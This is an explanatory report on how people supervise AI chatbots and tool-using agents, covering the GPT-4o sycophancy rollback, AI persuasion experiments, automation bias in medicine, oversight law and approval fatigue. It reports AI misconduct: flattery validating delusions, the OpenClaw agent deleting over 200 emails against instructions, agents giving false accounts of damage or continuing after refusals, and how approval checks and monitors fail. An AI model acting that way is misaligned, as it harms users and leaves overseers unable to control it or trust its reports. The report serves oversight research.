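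The time available to check an answer depends on who is checking it. A user can often wait a day before acting on it, or ask a doctor first. The provider has only a few seconds before the answer appears. An automatic filter can work that quickly, but a human reviewer will nearly always see the answer after it has appeared.

Information is the weak condition for supervising a chatbot, because the user is usually the only person who sees the answer. A factory inspector examines goods that somebody else will buy, but a chatbot's user has to check an answer that she will use herself. If it misleads her, there may be nobody else to notice.

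### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

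The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, so OpenAI had to weigh their concerns against the good results. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

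The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the fault and two more to remove it.

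OpenAI was monitoring usage and user feedback over that weekend, but much of the alarm came from outside the company. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of flattery, including support for outright delusions, and growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. It probably helped that many people saw the same odd behaviour at once and could compare notes, which they couldn't have done if the fault had appeared in only a few private conversations.

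The trial with users is the most worrying part, because people who enjoy flattery are poor judges of whether a model flatters too much. Their approval was one of OpenAI's main reasons to launch. Similar approval had helped to train the model, so the trial was biased in the same way as the model. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the figures look good. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

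OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that linked the model to several cases of serious harm after long conversations. At least 13 lawsuits allege that it harmed people. These links don't establish that the chatbot caused the harm. But if the claims are right, OpenAI removed the conspicuous flattery in five days, while more serious harm continued for much longer in conversations that few other people could see. OpenAI says its later default model, GPT-5, cut sycophancy by more than two thirds.

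### Can readers tell when a chatbot misleads them?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, to test how well AI can change people's minds. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute first released the study in June 2026. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

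The AI systems moved opinion further than any of the human groups, even though the researchers gave the human persuaders incentives, including cash prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the skilled groups. The debaters also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
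| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

Coaching didn't help the debaters much. Forty-three of them came back and practised against the AI that had beaten them, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally replied with 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were true.

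Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims, which is the most important result for oversight. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A user in this position can stop the chatbot and has plenty of time to check its claims, but has no reason to do either.

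In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

These results don't really refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, which covered only persuading people to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier test that asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. The same criticism applies to a £1 donation. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed their AI systems to persuade, so the study measures an ability and provides little evidence about what a chatbot does when someone asks it for something else, such as a recipe.

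The results still weaken the reassurance that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from their prediction. They think AI will be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. But a false belief can be enough to make an overseer fail, even if she never acts against her own interest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

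The effects also faded. When the researchers asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they offered people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus and detected no remaining effect on what they gave. This is reassuring for elections that are months away but less so for supervision, because a person has to stay persuaded only until she approves a payment.

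### Reading a billion conversations

If users can't always judge the answers they get, a provider can add a second check, such as an automatic filter backed by staff. This is difficult because the conversations that matter are rare and the total is enormous. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot. The Decoder calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this would be about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The figures are rough and the groups overlap.

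Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users who each have one conversation a week, and a filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations. The filter would produce about 1.2 million false alarms a week. If each takes ten minutes to review, the false alarms alone would take 200,000 hours, which is a 40-hour week for 5,000 people.

How much of that work is worthwhile depends on how common the problem is. If 0.07% of the conversations show signs of psychosis or mania and the filter catches every one, it finds 840,000 real cases, and about two alarms in five are genuine. If the problem appears in only one conversation in a million, there are 1,200 real cases and a thousand false alarms for each. If the provider made the filter stricter and cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, 500 reviewers would be enough, but the filter would probably miss more of the people it was meant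 to find.

Real cases are harder to filter than this example. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. A psychiatrist quoted in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) thinks users drift into personal matters because they already talk to the chatbot about everything else. Mills Rodrigo also blames the companies' secrecy for how little outside researchers know about chatbots' effects on mental health.

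A parent can also be a second reader. ChatGPT's version for teenagers, which OpenAI began to introduce in August 2026, can alert parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The non-profit Common Sense Media tested it with more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts often came late or never, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI replied that linking parent and teenager accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. The test was small and its results are disputed, but even by OpenAI's account, a parent can spend some hours wrongly believing that the alerts are active.

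Stopping a chatbot is relatively easy. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. It is much harder to see what a chatbot is telling each person, and the person best placed to notice a bad answer often believes it.

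## How well do people supervise automated systems?

Psychologists and engineers were studying how people supervise machines long before chatbots existed, mostly in aircraft and industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a problem that the field has never quite solved. A designer who considers human operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, which usually include noticing that the automatic system has failed and taking over from it. As the system improves, the operators get less practice at these tasks and become worse at them.

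People supervising automated systems fail to recognise problems for three reasons. Their attention drops when failures are rare, they defer to a system that is usually right, and the skill they need to judge it fades while it does the work.

### Watching for rare failures

Experiments on vigilance, some from 1950, showed that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that people can't do the basic job of looking out for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks, and operators pay little attention to equipment that has worked well for a long time. A common remedy is to make operators log readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy figures without taking them in.

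An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a slow leak, for example, the controller might open the inlet valve slightly further every hour. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open and the tank begins to empty. An operator who watches only the level discovers the leak when there is little time left to deal with it.

Boredom only partly explains why people supervise automation poorly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that operators become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Most people who supervise an AI system at work have other things to do, so they are probably closer to these operators than to someone who only watches a screen where little happens.

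Supervisors find it harder to stay alert as a system becomes more reliable. Suppose an AI system that assesses insurance claims makes a serious error once in 2,000 claims, and a supervisor reviews 100 claims a day. She will see a serious error about once every four working weeks. If the developer halves the error rate, customers are better off, but the supervisor has to stay alert for about eight working weeks to catch one error.

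### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Automation bias can be reasonable. Suppose an AI system reads X-rays correctly 95% of the time and a doctor working alone is right 85% of the time. If she overrules the system whenever they disagree, the final answers are her own, so 85% are right. If she always accepts its answer, 95% are right, but her check adds nothing. She can improve on 95% only if she can tell which of their disagreements the system got wrong.

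Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in industrial plants. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then gives the operator what she called the "impossible task" of checking its decisions.

Automation bias leads people to follow a system's wrong suggestions or to miss something because the system didn't point it out. Sánchez (2026) describes experiments on both kinds of error in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

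In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists. The drop was smaller for very experienced ones, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

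The researchers invented the suggestions, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez therefore warns against applying the figures to real clinics. The suggestions were also wrong much more often than those of AI systems in clinical use. How this affects the result is unclear, because frequent errors do more damage overall but also give people more chances to become suspicious.

A smaller experiment tested how well people detect cancers that AI misses. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. They seem to have treated the lack of a prompt as a sign that no cancer was present. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so this result also points to a possible risk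 and does not estimate normal performance.

Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases. The group given the errors reasoned less accurately. Sánchez points out that because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded from earlier research that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

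People also defer to human experts. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, doctors were told that the same bad advice came from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. A hospital that replaced its AI system with a confident senior doctor could have much the same problem.

A person with the final say can also make the result worse, even when the system's advice is good. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

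### Losing the skill to judge the system

An operator who runs a process by hand learns how it responds. According to Bainbridge, once a computer takes over, the operator's timing and sense of how much to adjust the controls are among the first skills to deteriorate. The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing at any moment. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do so.

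The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong. The process may then need unusual corrections, which take more skill than normal, and he has less skill than he used to. When a reading swings the wrong way, he can't easily tell whether the original fault or his own clumsy correction caused it. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of supervisors, who would never have run a plant by hand as the first ones had.

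A study of Polish endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, suggests that something similar may happen with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists carried out without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced an AI detection system. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. This is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, not about 6% as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it.

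The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre UK that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the clinics started using AI, from 795 to 1,382 (also published by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

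A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

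| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Between the first and last phases, detection rates fell for six doctors, rose for five and hardly changed for two. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect. For the experienced doctors, the trial probably rules out a lasting loss as large as the one in Poland, if the two measures are comparable.

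Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it in some examinations when researchers measured their performance in others. Any effect on performance may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a doctor who moves to a clinic without AI, but less so for oversight, because an overseer has to catch the system's mistakes while she is relying on it.

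### When human checking works

In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, AI and radiologists together did better than radiologists alone. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. More cancers might have turned up between screenings if the readers had been relying on AI that missed them, but this did not happen. In a separate trial of 685 patients, AI support during colonoscopy raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

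Sánchez suggests that people can work well with AI when its advice is quick to check. In these trials, the AI pointed to a particular spot, which the doctor could look at again in a moment. Checking a written diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. Sánchez's hypothesis fits the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues quite well. Their radiologists also read mammograms, but received a suggested rating for the whole case instead of a place to look. The form of the advice can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Swedish trial also used a real AI system that was right far more often.

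None of this proves that the human check improved the results. The Swedish trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it shows that AI helped radiologists but can't show how much the radiologists added. Results can also improve on average but get worse in particular cases, such as the cancers that the British readers missed when the AI missed them too.

Checking individual cases also can't reveal every kind of failure. About 88% of the alerts from the sepsis tool that Epic sold to hospitals were false alarms, but doctors received them one patient at a time. No doctor could have worked out from their own patients how badly the tool performed overall. Somebody had to compare its results with what happened to the patients across thousands of cases.

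### Can better design keep overseers alert?

Bainbridge thought designers should help operators instead of just telling them to concentrate. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because gradual failures are hard to detect. If operators have to check a computer's decisions, the computer should make those decisions in a way and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Operators should also control the process by hand for a short time on every shift, or practise on a simulator. Bainbridge pointed out that the most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, which is a problem for a company that automated to save money.

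In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents. They think the way companies design agents now makes people worse at supervising them. Users have their own tasks to finish, but also have to judge the agent's plans, reasoning and use of software tools. These appear faster than users can read them, so users start to take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code must be correct if it passes the automatic tests.

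Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop:

1. A tired overseer approves plans that sound fluent and confident.
2. The developer counts each approval as a success and uses it in training.
3. The agent learns to produce plans that are easy to approve, with confident summaries and less detail.
4. The overseer finds even less to question, so she checks less carefully.

OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o shows that part of this loop is realistic, but nobody has shown the whole loop in operation. Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from older automation, studies of chatbot users and programmers' accounts of their own work. They make a good case for measuring how supervising agents for months affects people, but they don't measure it themselves.

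Some of their remedies are up to developers, and others are up to the organisations that use agents. Developers could ask users to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, and could group related actions for review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have them do some of the work without AI. They could also stop setting output targets that discourage careful checking, and avoid asking people to approve work that benefits them. These measures should also reduce approval fatigue.

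Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output. If a reviewer misses them, her manager has direct evidence that her attention has slipped and can give her a break or more training. Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, artificially increasing the number of failures, because it might keep operators alert but they would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted could solve part of this problem. Monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers could use the results against them.

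Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested these measures together, and making people check more carefully has drawbacks. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators did worse with computer help because they still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer was extra work. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that stop them from relying too heavily on AI.

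Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect users to adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine leaves the user to decide what to do with a list of pages, while an agent asks her to authorise actions as part of a longer plan. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Doctors in the Norwegian trial showed no lasting loss of skill, which gives some support to the more optimistic view. But the trial tested a system that draws a box around a polyp, which is much easier to supervise than an agent.

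### Laws that require human oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. A government agency can then defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its decisions, which makes the algorithm seem more acceptable without making it safer. The agency and the software's vendor can also avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

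Johann Laux, who leads a research project on oversight law at the Oxford Internet Institute, said on the institute's podcast in February 2026 that studies have found people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If the human can't do the job, he said, that trust is misplaced. He also borrowed the researcher Madeleine Elish's comparison of the human overseer to the crumple zone of a car. The overseer takes the blame after an accident, which protects the technology, even if the overseer had no real chance to prevent it.

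Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This wouldn't make any individual overseer better at her job. Its main advantage is that an agency could no longer assume that its reviewers catch mistakes.

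Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stay aware of automation bias. On paper, Article 14 covers information and means quite well, and the drafters clearly knew about the research on automation bias.

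Being aware of automation bias doesn't seem to protect people from it. The doctors in Pakistan had completed a course on AI and still followed bad advice. An overseer can also have all the powers that Article 14 describes without knowing when to use them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, therefore argues that the rules should require overseers to show that they can override the system, and that employers should give them regular practice without AI.

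Whether Article 14 improves oversight may depend on how companies have to show that they comply. In Laux's example, a company could give an employee two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then tick a box to say that it has instructed her. It could instead test whether she catches errors after reading the sheets. Laux prefers the test, but admits that it is slower and more expensive.

Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. When the EU was still considering the delay, Laux said the reason was a lack of technical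 standards for how to carry out human oversight. He said the International Organization for Standardization was working on one but was not close to finishing it.

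## What happens to oversight when an AI system can use software tools?

A chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. Once a developer connects the same model to a mail program, a file system or a payment service, software can carry out the model's proposals within seconds, without anyone reading them first. The user still gives the first instruction, but the model chooses most of the steps that follow.

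### The agent's cycle

A harness is the program that connects a model to its tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle a harness runs. Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks an agent to sort last year's receipts and total them by month.

1. The model reads the request and proposes an action, such as listing the files in the receipts folder.
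2. The harness compares the proposal with its rules. It may run the action at once, refuse it, or ask the treasurer to approve it.
3. The harness carries out the action and collects the result, in this case a list of files.
4. The model receives the list and proposes the next action, such as opening the first receipt.

The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the treasurer ends the session. If there are 300 receipts to open, rename and add up, her one sentence could lead to 900 actions. Zhong and colleagues write that a session can run to hundreds of cycles.

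The treasurer can approve each action at the second step, watch the results appear and interrupt if something looks wrong, or leave the agent alone and check the folder when it has finished. Interrupting the agent stops it from taking further actions but doesn't undo what it has already done.

She also can't predict the 200th action from her own request, because each result affects what the model proposes next. If the agent wrongly classifies a folder as containing only duplicates early on, it may delete that folder an hour later, and the deletion will look like a sensible part of the job.

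### The OpenClaw case

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was using to help manage her messages, had deleted her email while she tried to stop it. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. After she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails without asking.

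The main inbox was much larger, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process programmers call compaction. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* says the failure happened during compaction, and Dataconomy reports that compaction removed her instruction to wait.

Yue saw what was happening but couldn't stop it from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post that IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces. The agent later generated an apology and a promise that it wouldn't happen again, but the promise offered little assurance because the agent had just lost an instruction. The case attracted attention mainly because of Yue's job, which Fortune (2026) describes as research on superintelligence alignment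 and safety.

Yue had the information she needed and a little time, but she could not stop the agent until she reached the computer. Her weeks of testing probably gave her false confidence, since a small inbox may never have triggered compaction. Her instruction to wait was only text in the conversation. If she had given the agent permission to read her mail but not to delete it, the mail program would have refused the deletions even if the model had lost her instruction.

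The press accounts rest on Yue's own posts, but other users have described the same kind of failure. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found 28 in which compaction had removed the user's instructions. In 38 reports, including some of those 28, the model ignored instructions it had.

### Approval fatigue

A harness can enforce approval more reliably than a written request can, because it waits until the user clicks. But someone who has to click hundreds of times may stop reading the requests. This approval fatigue can make a stricter safeguard less safe, as the following example with invented figures shows. An agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful, and one of two guards selects which actions to send to a human reviewer.

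| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to the reviewer | 5 | 500 |
| Harmful actions among them | 3 | 5 |
| Share of those that the reviewer catches | 90% | 20% |
| Harmful actions stopped, on average | 2.7 | 1 |

Guard B sends every harmful action to a human reviewer but still stops fewer of them than Guard A. It would do better than Guard A only if its reviewer caught more than 54% of the harmful actions. Guard A, though, is very good at choosing which actions to send. If it picked five at random, it would include a harmful one only about once in forty attempts, so even an alert reviewer would have almost nothing to catch.

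The example follows a comparison in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), which models the effect on 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of requests. After that, its reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it catches only 20% of dangerous actions. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests falls to 20% at the 65th request.

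When every action was sent to this reviewer for approval, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. The best policy in the simulation still sent most actions to a person, partly because Turan chose difficult cases. By his own labels, two thirds of them needed approval or blocking, whereas nearly all actions in ordinary work are harmless.

The simulation involved no people. As Turan says, its result follows from his assumption that reviewers tire. He also used three AI personas as stand-ins for reviewers to test how far people might agree about risk. The cautious persona considered 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. Real reviewers might disagree about which five actions in the invented example are harmful, although the example assumes that they all agree.

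*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and decided whether to approve the agent's requests. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

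The decline supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse. But he also assumed that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous command, while Anthropic's fresh reviewers caught about one in six. If that is typical, rest breaks alone won't help much. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

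In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because an attentive user would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

### An experiment with rules written in advance

Users could avoid some of the clicking by deciding in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and paperwork. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task and seven went beyond it, including reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

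Participants used one of three permission systems:

- 34 people approved or refused every action;
- 44 people had an AI model that allowed some actions automatically and sent them the rest, including all seven that overreached;
- 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

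Yan preregistered the study, recording the planned outcomes and analysis before collecting the main data. This makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for people with the automatic check. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers' blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rule writers and the people with the automatic check was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

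The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to decide on requests during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching ones they saw. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so automatically. Every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, though they couldn't have known in advance that all of these actions would be overreach.

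Even those who had to decide on every action accepted 96 of 238 overreaching requests, or about 40%. Yan reports this as an exploratory finding, which deserves less weight than the preregistered comparison. "Overreach" also meant that the task hadn't called for the action, not that the action was harmful, so the 40% isn't quite an error rate. One request was to phone the airport and confirm a flight, and 88% of this group accepted it. Without that request, their acceptance rate falls to 32%.

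Some approvals do look like lapses. Before the simulated day began, participants said which actions they never wanted the assistant to take. Participants in the group that wrote rules received 56 requests for such actions and approved 24 of them.

Fatigue doesn't explain these results well. The people who answered all 18 requests approved the smallest share of overreach, while those who wrote rules answered about 11 and approved the largest share. The comparison is imperfect because the rule writers saw only the requests they had set to "ask", and Yan can't say why they approved such a large share. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone.

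The study has other weaknesses. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, and Yan added some people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, though the original random sample gave a similar result. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects the user.

### How programmers supervise agents at work

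Programmers have more experience with agents than Yan's participants and more to lose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these figures are self-reported, the true rates of carelessness are probably higher.

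One interviewee said that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, describing a deadline three hours away, said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. About three quarters of practitioners look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This selective review is a sensible use of limited time, but it can miss dangerous requests that look routine.

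Many also prefer interrupting an agent to approving its actions. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. Anthropic's usage data, published in February 2026, show a similar pattern. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. The rate of interruptions also rises over the same period, from about 5% to 9%.

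Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each step to intervening when needed, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. That is plausible, since experienced users know better where an agent tends to go wrong. But Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026).

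The data also can't show how often users failed to interrupt the agent when something went wrong. The longest sessions now run for more than forty minutes without a stop, but people can watch a quiet display attentively for only about half an hour. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information.

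Refusing an agent's request can also leave a supervisor unsure whether the agent has complied. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but carried on with the job, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out every action that would achieve the same end.

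### What 290 reports of damaged files show

The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected run from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, an agent caused confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The reports can't show how often agents damage files, because people rarely post publicly when nothing goes wrong. They are more useful for showing how safeguards fail.

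User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script gives the script's name but not the changes it will make, so even a careful user has little information to judge it by, and more time wouldn't help.

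Users could not rely on the agent to tell them what had gone wrong. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's response, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account of events. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but often too late to undo it. Of the reports that mention whether people could recover their files, 40% describe permanent loss of at least some of them.

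### Alternatives to approving every action

Narrow permissions would have saved Yue's email, but people often can't predict what an agent will need. If the limits are too tight, the agent gets stuck and the user loosens them. In one case collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run.

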